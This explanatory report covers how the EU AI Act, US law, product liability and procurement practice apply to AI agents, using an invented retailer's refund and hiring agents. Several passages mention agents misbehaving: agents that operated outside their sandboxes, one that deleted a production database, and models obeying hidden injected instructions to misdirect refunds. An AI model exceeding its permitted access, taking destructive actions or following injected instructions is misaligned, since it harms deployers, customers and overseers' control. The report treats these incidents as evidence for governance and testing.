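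Annex XII does not list test results, but Article 53 requires the documents to give builders a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. The refund agent's platform provider could therefore argue that it needs to know how often hidden instructions get past the model in a function call. The model developer could reply that the same article protects its trade secrets. The Act doesn't specify how much detail is enough.

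Under Article 53, only companies that integrate the model into a system are entitled to these documents. If the retailer is only a deployer, the model developer owes it nothing under this article. The platform provider receives the documents but has no general duty to pass them on to a customer whose agent is not high-risk. For the refund agent, the information that the law requires developers to share can therefore stop at the platform, and the retailer has to rely on the public system card or its contract. Developers of openly licensed models do not have to prepare either set of documents unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

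Models with systemic risk are, roughly, the most capable ones, and the Commission can take a model's autonomy and use of tools into account when it designates them. Their developers have further duties, which a voluntary code of practice sets out in detail. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that developers that follow the code have to test a model with tools and scaffolding as well as on single questions, and look for risks such as collusion with other AI systems. This is much closer to a test of an agent than anything in Annex XII. But the results go into a report for the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, and the Act gives neither the platform provider nor the retailer a right to see that report.

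Signing the code may also help a developer less than it once seemed. The European Parliament and Council state in the 2026 amendment that such codes grant no presumption of conformity with the Act, although Gardhouse and colleagues write that complying with the code creates one. Developers can still rely on an approved code to show how they comply.

These rules are so new that there is little enforcement to judge. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) dates the start of enforcement to 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. The AI Office has since sent model developers its first formal requests for information. According to Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, the requests cover security, independent testing and monitoring after release. A platform provider that can't get its Annex XII documents can complain to the AI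 Office.

### What a hiring agent would need

Suppose the fictional retailer's hiring agent reads applications, ranks the candidates, rejects the bottom half and invites the top ten to interviews. In the simplest case, the platform company sells the agent as a finished hiring product, which makes the company the provider of a high-risk system and the retailer the deployer.

The provider must write a technical file before selling the agent and keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents, which include the agent's purpose and version, its architecture, any components from other companies, the software it interacts with, its known limitations and the measures for human oversight. The file must also contain signed and dated test reports and a record of changes. It would cover much of what practitioners wanted from an agent card, with better evidence. But the provider prepares it for the authorities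 and doesn't have to show it to customers. In most cases the provider assesses its own compliance, so no outsider reads the file before the product goes on sale. Under the 2026 amendment, small and medium-sized companies may use a simplified form.

Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its life. The records must help people spot risks and monitor the system's operation, but the Act specifies minimum entries only for remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. The article does not expressly require the hiring agent's log to contain every tool call or the model version. A sensible provider would include both. If rejections suddenly rose from 50% to 70%, the retailer would need the model version to check whether an update was the cause.

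The instructions for use required by Article 13 are the main document the deployer receives. They must cover the agent's purpose, its tested accuracy, foreseeable circumstances in which it could cause harm, how people should oversee it, and how to collect and read the logs. For the hiring agent, accuracy will be the hardest entry to fill in. Gardhouse and colleagues object that measuring accuracy requires a correct answer, which many agents' tasks don't have. In their example, an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance has to balance efficiency, fairness and local priorities. Hiring is similar, since reasonable managers disagree about candidates. A refund is much easier to check against the order and the policy, but the refund agent's provider has no duty to report the agent's accuracy.

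As deployer, the retailer has its own duties under Article 26. It must use the agent as instructed, monitor it, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If an applicant complains after eight months, the retailer may already have lawfully deleted the log, unless another law required it to keep the data longer. If the retailer controls the input data, it must make sure the data suit the agent's purpose. It must appoint supervisors with the competence, training and authority for the job. It must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. If the agent appears to create a serious risk, the retailer must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities.

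None of this requires the retailer to write an authorization record. Article 26 requires it to follow the provider's instructions and assign supervisors, but not to list which actions the agent may take or who approved them. The World Economic Forum's profile would still be a convenient way to show that the retailer had organized its supervision. Even Article 26 does not apply to the refund agent, so all such records for it are voluntary.

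A system in a listed area can be exempt from the high-risk rules if it only does something minor, such as a narrow procedural task. An agent that copies applicants' addresses into a spreadsheet might qualify, but one that ranks applicants would not, because the exemption excludes systems that profile people. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption may be narrower than many providers expect. A provider that uses the exemption must still document its reasons before putting the system on the market.

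A transitional rule also exempts some existing products. If the platform company lawfully sells the first copy of its hiring agent before 2 December 2027, it may keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. This exemption is less useful for agents than for software that rarely changes, because agents change often. The amendment doesn't specify whether replacing the model counts as a significant change in design, although a new model can alter an agent's behavior more than a new screen or menu would.

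### When a deployer becomes the provider

Suppose instead that the platform sells only a general agent builder, and the retailer's personnel department writes the instructions, connects the applications inbox and starts sorting candidates. Under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose of an existing system in a way that makes the system high-risk becomes its provider. The retailer would then have to produce the technical file for an agent whose platform and model it did not build. A company also becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

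The platform company would no longer be the provider of that particular system, but under the 2026 amendment it would have to cooperate with the retailer as the new provider. Where relevant, it must supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and failure modes, and give the retailer access for testing. The retailer would want much the same for its refund agent, but has to negotiate for it.

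However, the duty to cooperate does not apply if the platform company has clearly prohibited customers from turning its product into a high-risk system. This is reasonable, because a company should be able to refuse uses it did not design its product for. But a retailer that ignores the restriction takes on all of a provider's duties and loses its claim to the documents it needs to fulfill them. The personnel department should therefore read the platform's terms before it connects the inbox.

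A platform that promotes its builder for hiring probably can't avoid high-risk duties by forbidding that use in its terms. Gardhouse and colleagues report that, under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone is not enough if the provider's other materials indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. On this reading, the provider of a builder for "any business task" could have high-risk duties before any customer uses it to sort job applications. The law firm Arthur Cox adds that the draft covers agentic systems that coordinate linked actions for a high-risk purpose. The retailer therefore couldn't expect to avoid the rules by having one agent score candidates and another send the rejections.

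Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and any company that supplies it with a model, tool, service or component. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. If the hiring agent uses another company's software to extract qualifications from CVs, that company must sign one. Suppliers that make tools publicly available under a free and open-source license are exempt, so the requirement may not cover many of the free connectors that agents use. The refund agent's payment company needs no agreement under the Act, because that agent is not high-risk.

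It is still unclear how much configuration makes a customer a provider, and whether a model update substantially modifies an agent. The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25* depends partly on whether the provider foresaw or planned the change in its original assessment, so a provider that plans for updates may be better placed. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidance that the Commission has promised on responsibilities along the value chain and on substantial modification. The Commission announced that it would develop the value-chain guidelines in 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025), but they do not appear to have come out by early December 2026. Companies still have a year before the high-risk duties begin, but many will sign contracts with their platforms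 before then.

### Telling people that they are dealing with an agent

Article 50 is the most important duty already in force on AI systems for the refund agent. The agent's provider must design it so that people know they are dealing with AI by the time the conversation starts, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person.

Under the European Commission's July 2026 guidelines, an agent that books, buys, negotiates or handles correspondence should disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If the provider can't predict whether the agent will meet people, it must build and instruct the agent to identify itself wherever it is reasonably likely to do so. The agent should also identify itself to the person instructing it at key steps, such as authorization. The guidelines are not binding, and the duty to name the person behind the agent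 goes further than the wording of Article 50, which requires only that people know they are interacting with AI. A court might not accept this extra duty, though it would help anyone who receives an unexpected message from an agent.

In the invented case, the customer should see a notice when the chat opens, even if an employee might step in later. The employee who approves a €300 refund should also be able to tell that the request comes from an agent. When the complaints agent asks the refund agent for a payment, neither needs to identify itself to the other, because the guidelines exclude background calls between systems whose outputs are not meant to reach a person. If a shopper's own AI assistant makes the request, the retailer should not rely on that exclusion, because the answer is meant to reach the shopper. A cardholder whose refund is misdirected gets no notice, because they never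 interact with the agent.

Article 50 makes the provider responsible for this notice, but business platforms generally leave it to the deployer. The guidelines treat a company that sells a finished agent as the provider if customers use the agent without modification. An organization that develops its own chatbot and runs it under its own name is also a provider. The refund agent falls between these examples, because the retailer added a refund policy and a payment tool to another company's builder and put its own name on the chat. Whichever company counts as the provider, the retailer should check that customers see the notice.

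The Article 50 duty could change common practice, since Staufer and colleagues found no documented default disclosure for most of the 30 agents they studied. But it probably won't help a website operator such as Amazon recognize an agent like Comet. If the agent fills in an order form and no person is at the other end, Article 50 doesn't entitle anyone to a notice.

Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a form that software can detect. According to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency*, systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. The mark identifies the content as artificial but doesn't identify the company responsible for the agent that wrote it.

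### Whether passing on documents is enough

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this system suits agents badly because it assumes that an AI system has clear boundaries when it goes on the market, that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards, and that each company involved has a distinct role. But an agent's risks depend heavily on the tools, permissions and environment it gets later.

They illustrate this with Anthropic's experiment in which its Claude model ran a vending machine. After Anthropic improved the setup, the agent did much better in the company's own offices. The same system then lost more than $1,000 at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, where it gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. An accurate report of its performance at Anthropic would therefore have misled a buyer at the Journal.

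The refund agent shows the same weakness in the Act's categories. If the invented retailer raised the upper limit from €500 to €50,000 and let the agent change orders, the agent could do far more damage. Its purpose would still be refunds, so the Act would require no more documentation. Purpose can also be hard to classify. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study in which experts could not conclusively place nearly 40% of 106 AI uses in a risk category. The study dates from March 2023, before lawmakers agreed the final text, so the share may be lower today.

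Their second objection is the "many-hands problem", in which several companies shape an agent's behavior and none has complete information about it. The Act relies on companies further up the supply chain to tell those further down what they need to know. But a model developer can't foresee every risk that arises once its model has particular tools and instructions. The refund agent's 3% failure rate in the invented tests, for example, came from the combination of the model, the platform's prompt, the refund policy and the payment function. No supplier could have disclosed that rate, because nobody knew it until the retailer tested the whole agent.

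Gardhouse and colleagues see another gap in tool suppliers, which are neither model providers nor system providers under the Act. The written agreements in Article 25 cover them only when the agent is high-risk, and the companies negotiate the contents themselves. When agents from several companies interact, the necessary information may be spread across so many companies that no contract between two of them would capture it all. The researchers suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information companies already report.

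The Commission is right that existing definitions cover agents, but this doesn't answer Gardhouse and colleagues, who accept that the Act applies and object that its duties don't fit. A stronger reply is that the Act is less static than they suggest. The Commission told Soares that developers of the most advanced models must manage systemic risks from the start of training until the model is retired. Providers of high-risk systems must keep their files up to date and monitor their products after sale, and the amended Article 25 gives some new providers a right to access for testing as well as to documents.

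There is also a case for leaving most agents out. The European Parliament and Council delayed the high-risk rules partly because compliance had proved more burdensome than expected. Requiring a full technical file for every refund agent would cost small retailers a lot, and many of the files would go unread. A lighter duty to test the finished agent, and to retest it after a change of model or tools, would address the many-hands problem more directly. Whether this duty applies could depend on what an agent can do, such as move money above a certain amount, as well as on its purpose.

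Any such duty would need a regulator able to check the results. National authorities can demand documents and data for high-risk systems, and in some circumstances source code. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models and systems whose provider is in the same corporate group as the model's developer. It would therefore oversee both OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and the model inside it, while a national authority would normally oversee the hypothetical retailer's agents. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the AI Office had about 125 staff across all its units in late 2025. METR, a private organization that mainly evaluates the risks of advanced models acting as agents, had 30 staff for that task alone.

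People harmed by an agent have less access to the documents than regulators do. They can complain to a national authority, but the Act gives them no right to sue, so they have to sue under other laws, such as those on product liability.

### Frontier-model laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act avoid the problem of classifying each use because their main duties depend on who develops the model. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the laws concentrate on large developers, so they may miss risks from capable agents that smaller companies build or deploy.

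Both laws cover models rather than agents as such. In California, a developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a report that includes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. The largest developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risks, which can include risks from a model acting with little human supervision. A platform provider that only builds on somebody else's model has no such duty, and neither does a retailer that deploys the result. The hypothetical retailer could at least read the published California report. The EU's Annex XII documents may contain more of what the retailer needs, but the model developer doesn't have to give them to anyone except companies that build systems with the model.

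## Who is liable when an agent causes harm

Suppose a retailer's refund agent sends a customer's €90 refund to someone else's account. Her claim against the retailer is simple because it still owes her €90, and she doesn't have to explain which company's software failed. Claims get harder when the harmed person has no contract with any of the companies, when the loss is much larger than the price of an order, or when the retailer wants a supplier to share the cost.

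Apart from contract, a harmed person has four main routes. The details differ between countries.

| Route | Whom it reaches | What the person must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, including careless misstatement | Usually the deployer; a supplier if it owed the person a duty of care | A duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and a resulting loss |
| Agency law | A company that acts through somebody else; under some statutes, the helper too | That the company gave the helper a task, or appeared to, and that the harm came from carrying it out |
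| Product liability | The maker of a product or of a defective component | A defect, a kind of harm that the law covers, and a link between them |
| Consumer and discrimination law | The business that deals with the consumer; the employer, and sometimes its supplier | A misleading or unfair practice, or worse treatment or results for a protected group |

### Blaming the agent

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) was an early case about whether a company is liable for what its chatbot tells a customer. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. The answer linked to a page with the real policy, which didn't allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused to pay and argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives,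 including a chatbot.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website. It found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also found that he had reasonably relied on the answer, and saw no reason he should have checked one part of the site against another. It awarded him about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees. The decision was final for his claim, but small-claims decisions do not bind other courts. The case also involved a chatbot that could only give information. By the same reasoning, the invented retailer would have to pay if its agent gave a customer the wrong deadline for returning a sofa and she lost her refund by relying on it.

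California has since ruled out a broader version of Air Canada's argument. Under Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316), in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used AI cannot defend itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That wording could cover the model developer, the platform provider and the deployer. But the law does not create a new claim. The harmed person still has to prove negligence, for example, and each company can still offer evidence that it didn't cause the harm, couldn't have foreseen it or was less at fault than another company.

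The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, takes a similar view of autonomy. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied it. One of its examples is a refund agent. The business should design the agent around customers' legal rights and its own returns policy, and have someone with suitable experience regularly review the agent's conversations. If the agent keeps forgetting an extended returns period, the business should quickly correct the prompts. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The guidance is not legally binding, as the law firm RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents*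 (2026), but the consumer law behind it is.

On 30 October 2026, the CMA and the other three regulators in the DRCF also published a joint statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), on how existing law applies to personal AI agents, which act for a consumer rather than a business. If existing law applies, a company can't escape its duties just because its agent acts autonomously. In November the DRCF (2026) wrote to ministers about what the regulators expect from companies that sell such agents.

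Meta launched one of these agents, Muse, in the UK on 24 November. In a statement that day, the CMA (2026) made suppliers responsible for understanding and acting on an agent's risks, because they know far more than their customers about how it works. It added that an agent's terms should not contain surprises about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Meta had already changed its terms after talks with the CMA. Both documents concentrate on the company that deals with the consumer (the retailer in the invented example, Meta for Muse), so the retailer would have to look elsewhere for what its own suppliers owe it.

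At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), objected to describing agents as if they were people, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *A view from DC*. Ferguson compared agents to ordinary tools, which people don't treat as the problem when they work as instructed. Hennis (2026), in *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction*, points out that these were conference remarks, not a rule, and that Reuters understood them to be about developers. Hennis would apply them to deployers too, because a deployer's own staff often give an agent its instructions. The comparison works well for an agent that does what somebody asked, but it is less helpful when the refund agent pays the wrong person, because nobody told it to do that.

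Zweifel-Keegan reports that the FTC has also opened a formal inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR, which reportedly covers incidents in which agents operated outside their sandboxes. Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* adds that the agency plans to seek testimony from executives. But Ferguson has opposed penalizing a developer just because its customers could misuse a general-purpose tool. He dissented in 2024 when the FTC took action against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, and under his leadership the agency later canceled its order against the company. The FTC may therefore be more likely to act against a developer over agents it runs itself than over a model it rents to others. Consumers can't sue under the FTC Act, so they would need another law to claim compensation.

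### When a supplier acts for the deployer

*Mobley v. Workday* tests whether a job applicant can sue the company that supplied hiring software as well as the employer that used it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and that every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. In 2023 he sued Workday in federal court in California, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

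US laws against employment discrimination cover employers and their agents. "Agent" here has its older legal meaning of a person or company that acts on another's behalf, so Workday could be an employer's agent whether or not its software is an AI agent. In July 2024 the court let Mobley proceed on this theory because he had plausibly alleged that employers gave Workday part of their traditional role of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. A company that only supplies a spreadsheet or an email program has no such role. The court dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but kept those based on unequal results, which would require him to prove that the software disproportionately excluded a protected group.

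In May 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim. Neither interim ruling decides whether Workday's software discriminated, which the company denies.

The hypothetical retailer's hiring agent, which rejects the bottom half of applicants, would raise the same issue in the United States. If the platform company sold the agent as a finished hiring product, an applicant could argue that the retailer had delegated rejections to it. That argument would be weaker if the platform company sold only a general agent builder and the retailer wrote the ranking criteria, and weaker still against the model developer. The applicant could also sue the retailer in each case.

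Agency law can also make a company liable for promises it never authorized. If a human employee appears to have the authority to offer a refund, a customer can often rely on the offer even if it breaks an internal rule. Courts may not apply this doctrine directly to software, which is not a legal person, but they could well reach the same result. If the refund agent promises a customer €600 and the retailer's authorization record prohibits refunds above €500, the retailer could still have to pay the full amount, because the customer has never seen the record and has no reason to suspect a limit.

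### When an agent uses another company's website

In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, the plaintiff never chose to deal with the agent. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Amazon sued in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's Comet browser accessed Amazon's systems without authorization and that Perplexity had disguised the browser as a human user. Amazon relied on the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law, and its California equivalent. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to suppress a competitor. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Comet's agent to stay out of Amazon accounts while the case continued.

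On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted that order. The federal law applies to whoever intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. Rijo (2026) explains in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* that the judges decided Comet's assistant is a tool and the user is the one who accesses Amazon's computers. They based this partly on how the software works. Comet runs on the user's own machine and sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the page but never connect directly to Amazon's servers.

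This ruling is interim too. The appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to win on its hacking claims and sent the case back to the district court. On 10 September it rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Comet, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The law firm Ropes & Gray emphasizes in *Tool or Intruder* (2026) that the court decided the issue on the facts presented. Those facts could matter a lot for ChatGPT Agent, because it works on a virtual computer that OpenAI runs, and so OpenAI's own machines contact the website.

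Rijo notes that Amazon can still set rules for its site through its terms of service. The ruling interprets the word "access" in two anti-hacking laws. A negligence claim over a botched purchase would not depend on that word, so the ruling doesn't make users liable for everything an agent does or exempt developers from all liability.

Hacking laws don't fit agents well because they usually require intent. If an agent breaks into a system that nobody asked it to enter, a prosecutor may struggle to find a person who intended it. Zweifel-Keegan describes testimony on this point to a US Senate subcommittee by Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown. Ohm agrees that agents don't act independently of their creators, but thinks these laws are poorly suited to what agents do.

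### Claims against the maker

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, will make it easier to bring claims against software companies. Hennis explains that the directive treats software as a product and AI system providers as manufacturers, who are liable for defects even if nobody proves they were careless. The claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it.

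Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. Courts can consider its instructions, its foreseeable uses and its ability to keep learning after sale. The maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product, so someone harmed by an agent could have a claim against the model developer as well as the platform provider. The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

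The customer whose €90 went missing can't claim under the directive, because it covers death and injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that a person doesn't use for work, but not purely financial losses or discrimination. Only individuals can claim, so the retailer can't use it to recover its own losses either. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made fault-based claims over AI easier to bring, which leaves these claims mostly to national law.

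The directive could help in another hypothetical case, where a household agent turns off the heating in January to save money, the pipes burst, and water ruins the owner's furniture. The owner can claim compensation for the furniture from the agent's maker without showing who made a mistake or how.

She still has to prove a defect in software she can't inspect, so the directive includes rules on evidence. Once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. If the maker doesn't comply, the court presumes the product was defective unless the maker proves otherwise. The court can also presume a defect, or its link to the damage, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and she shows that the defect or link is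 likely.

Makers are usually not liable for a defect that arose after they sold the product, but they can still be liable if it came from a software update under their control or from their failure to supply an update needed for safety. If a new model made the household agent more likely to turn off the heating, the agent's maker could not rely on the old model's good record.

Hennis points out that a deployer can also become the maker if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service. A company that removed an agent's safety controls and connected it to machinery might qualify. One that only chose from the settings a platform offers probably would not, but courts have yet to decide which changes qualify.

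The older directive from 1985, which doesn't mention software, still applies to products sold before 9 December. Someone harmed in 2027 by an agent that has been on sale since 2025 may therefore first have to argue about which directive applies, especially if the maker has changed the agent substantially since then. In the United States, product liability is mainly state law, and courts disagree about whether software counts as a product.

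### Whether deployers should bear most of the liability

Holding deployers liable helps the people harmed, because they usually know which company they dealt with but may not know about the companies behind it. The deployer also chose to use an agent for the task, decided how much power to give it and gains from the savings. If the retailer had to pay for every misdirected refund, it would have good reason to lower the limits or check more payments.

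But a deployer may be unable to detect a flaw in the model. Suppose a flaw causes one serious error in every 10,000 requests. If the retailer tests the agent with 200 requests, it has about a 2% chance of seeing the error. After launch, with 10,000 requests a month, it would see about one case a month and might take each for an isolated mistake. If 1,000 such companies use the same model, they would have about 1,000 errors a month between them. The model developer is much better placed to find the pattern, provided that its customers report the errors and somebody collects the reports. If deployers had to pay for all the errors, the developer would have less reason to look for the flaw.

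Deployers might be able to recover the cost from their suppliers, but this depends on the contract, and a large supplier may have limited its liability to much less than the loss. A small retailer might also go bankrupt before it paid everyone. That is unlikely with €90 refunds, but quite possible if thousands of rejected job applicants sue together.

Courts have not settled how to divide liability for harm an agent causes. Compare the Cloud's *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns* reports that the technology policy council of the ACM, a computing society, examined a case in which an agent deleted a company's production database. The council found no case law to determine whether the model provider or another company is responsible for such harm. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also sees essential gaps in liability, especially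 for model developers. Agents that work with other agents add to the difficulty. The law firm Wiggin quotes the DRCF's warning that greater autonomy, opaque interactions and cascading errors "may make it harder to establish responsibility".

The deployer is still the right company for most harmed people to sue first, because they shouldn't have to investigate a supply chain to recover €90. But the deployer should then be able to recover its losses from a supplier whose flaw it could not reasonably have found. For the invented flaw, the retailer would be responsible for its refund limits and for checking complaints, and the model developer would be responsible for an error that no sensible test by the retailer would have revealed. This rule requires evidence of what each company knew and when.

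### Documents as evidence

Much of that evidence is in the documents that companies write about their agents, and the same document can help both sides. In *Moffatt*, the customer had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, while Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used. The airline also offered no evidence that it had taken care to make the chatbot accurate.

A system card can show that a developer gave a warning. Suppose the card for the refund agent's model reports that hidden instructions often succeed when the model calls a payment function, and an attacker uses this weakness to redirect refunds. If the retailer had read the card but tested nothing, its customers could argue that it had failed to take reasonable care. The warning would protect the developer less if it was vague, or if the platform provider received the details and never passed them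 on. The warning also proves that the developer knew about the weakness, so the developer may have to explain why it wasn't fixed.

The retailer's own tests create the same problem. In the invented agent card, two of 200 test chats produced an excessive refund that got past the payment limit. This result is good evidence that the retailer tested its agent before launch. If the retailer then launched the agent without changing anything, the result is also good evidence that the retailer knew about the failure and accepted it. The retailer's position would be much stronger if the card also recorded that it had lowered the limit and repeated the test.

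An authorization record can show that someone ignored a limit. The refund agent's record prohibits any change to an order. Suppose the retailer later lets the agent edit orders to save staff time, and the agent cancels the wrong customer's order. The record and the access settings together would show that the retailer broke its own rule. If the settings still gave the agent read-only access, and a platform fault let the change through, the same two documents would suggest that the platform provider was responsible.

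Activity logs may matter even more because nobody writes them with a lawsuit in mind. According to Hennis, Ferguson said that some companies had described their systems as acting beyond human control, but that audit trails later showed the systems following instructions. Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies will need logs that nobody can alter, showing who authorized a task, what the agent was permitted to do and which limits applied. Zweifel-Keegan calls this a de facto federal standard, which is too strong a term for something based on a conference remark, but such a log would be useful in almost any dispute. It could also clear a company by showing that an agent did something nobody had asked for or permitted, although under AB 316 that alone would not be a defense in California.

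Since documents can be used against the companies that write them, a cautious lawyer might advise writing fewer. The EU directive discourages companies from hiding evidence, because a court can presume a defect if they withhold it. It does less to make them produce evidence in the first place, because a court can order a maker to hand over the test reports it has, but not the results of tests it never ran. Negligence and consumer law partly make up for this, because a failure to test can itself count against a company. The CMA warns businesses that they may break the law if they take no appropriate steps to train an agent to comply, or don't check that their supplier has done so.

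## Using documentation to buy an agent

A supplier has the most reason to answer a customer's questions before the customer signs. Once the hypothetical retailer has connected its orders and payments to a platform, it would have to rebuild and retest the agent to switch. The retailer should therefore get its evidence before signing, along with a contractual right to more later.

| Step | Document | Who can supply it |
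|---|---|---|
| Define the use | Expected costs and savings; draft authorization record | Retailer |
| Request documents | System card for the exact model; list of tools and default settings; sample log; test results | Platform provider, which has to get the model documents from the developer; payment company for its own tool |
| Test the claims | Test cases and results | Retailer, using test access from the platform provider and payment company |
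| Write the contract | Terms on changes, logs, testing and losses | Platform provider and payment company, each for its own service |
| Accept the product | Signed test report; exported settings; final authorization record | Retailer, with the export from the platform provider |

### Defining the use

The first decision is whether to buy an agent at all. The World Economic Forum suggests an agent when a company can describe the goal and the limits but not every step. If the steps are fixed, ordinary automation is safer and easier to maintain. A retailer doesn't need an agent to process a form from a customer returning an unopened lamp within 30 days, but it might need one to handle a three-paragraph message about a sofa that arrived late, damaged and in the wrong color.

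The Forum also wants companies to write down the expected benefit before they commit. Suppose the retailer gets 5,000 refund requests a month and each takes an employee six minutes, or 500 hours altogether. An agent that handles 80% of them saves 400 hours, but supervising and testing it takes 60. At €20 an hour, the net saving is €6,800, or €6,300 after a €500 platform fee. In the earlier invented example, the old model wrongly paid out €2,400 a month, which would leave a saving of €3,900, and the updated model wrongly paid out €5,400, which would leave only €900. This calculation understates the benefit because employees would make some wrong refunds too, but the gap between the two models shows why the error rate is worth asking about before the price.

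### Requesting documents

The retailer should ask the platform provider specific questions, because a request for "your safety documentation" is likely to produce a brochure. It should ask which model version the agent will use, how often that model obeys hidden instructions in function calls, and what happens to a payment while it waits for approval. It should also ask for the log of one test refund, which will show whether the platform records the model version and the name of the employee who approved the payment. A description of the logging feature may not include those details.

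Governments have begun to standardize such requests. Russell Vought, director of the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), set the main federal rules for buying AI in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22. Agencies must tell bidders what documentation a "high-impact" use will require, including the information needed for an impact assessment. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is the main basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's rights or access to employment. A government version of the invented hiring agent would probably qualify, but the refund agent probably wouldn't.

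OMB added a shorter list for all large language models in memorandum M-26-04 of December 2025. Agencies should obtain at least an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way for users to report problems, and a model, system or data card. This is a sensible minimum for a chatbot, but it leaves out an agent's tools and access rights.

### What certificates cover

Platform providers often answer questions about safety with security certificates, which are useful but answer a different question.

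For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a company's controls for security and, if the company chooses, for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months. ISO/IEC 27001 certification means that a company has a system for managing risks to its information. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a similar standard for managing AI, and covers a company's policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and testing procedures.

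Suppose the refund agent confuses two customers with the same surname and pays €90 into the wrong account. Every control in the SOC 2 report and the ISO/IEC 27001 audit may still have worked, because nobody broke in and the agent used only the access it was supposed to have. The platform provider may also have followed its ISO/IEC 42001 procedures, since that standard requires a process for dealing with risk but doesn't limit misdirected refunds. The auditors examined the platform company, not the agent the retailer built from its own refund policy and payment tool.

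An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can still help a buyer ask better questions. The standard's list of controls includes testing, technical documentation and event logs. A company that leaves one out must justify the omission in its statement of applicability. The retailer can ask for that statement, and then for the test records that should exist.

AIUC-1, a standard for agents that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, comes closer to what the retailer needs. Certification includes technical tests of the product, repeated at least every quarter, for problems such as prompt injection, invented answers and unsafe tool calls. The company also arranges insurance for agents, which gives it a reason to find real weaknesses, although it also profits if more companies adopt the standard. If a certificate covers the platform's own support agent, the retailer would learn little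 from it about an agent with a different prompt and the power to move money. The retailer should ask which agent was tested, with which tools, and how often it failed.

### Testing on the buyer's own tasks

Under M-25-22, agencies must test products before awarding a contract, to the greatest extent practicable. They should also seek demonstrations that closely resemble real use. For independent evaluations, agencies must use data they have defined themselves, as similar as possible to what the system will encounter. The supplier should not have access to these data, which prevents it from preparing its product for the test, deliberately or by accident.

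The retailer could follow this rule by taking 200 requests from last year that it should have refused and replacing the customers' names. It would run them on the platform's test system, with a dummy payment function from the payment company. Keeping the requests secret is hard because the platform receives every request the agent processes. The retailer should therefore prohibit the platform from training on the test cases, and it should hold back a second set for acceptance testing.

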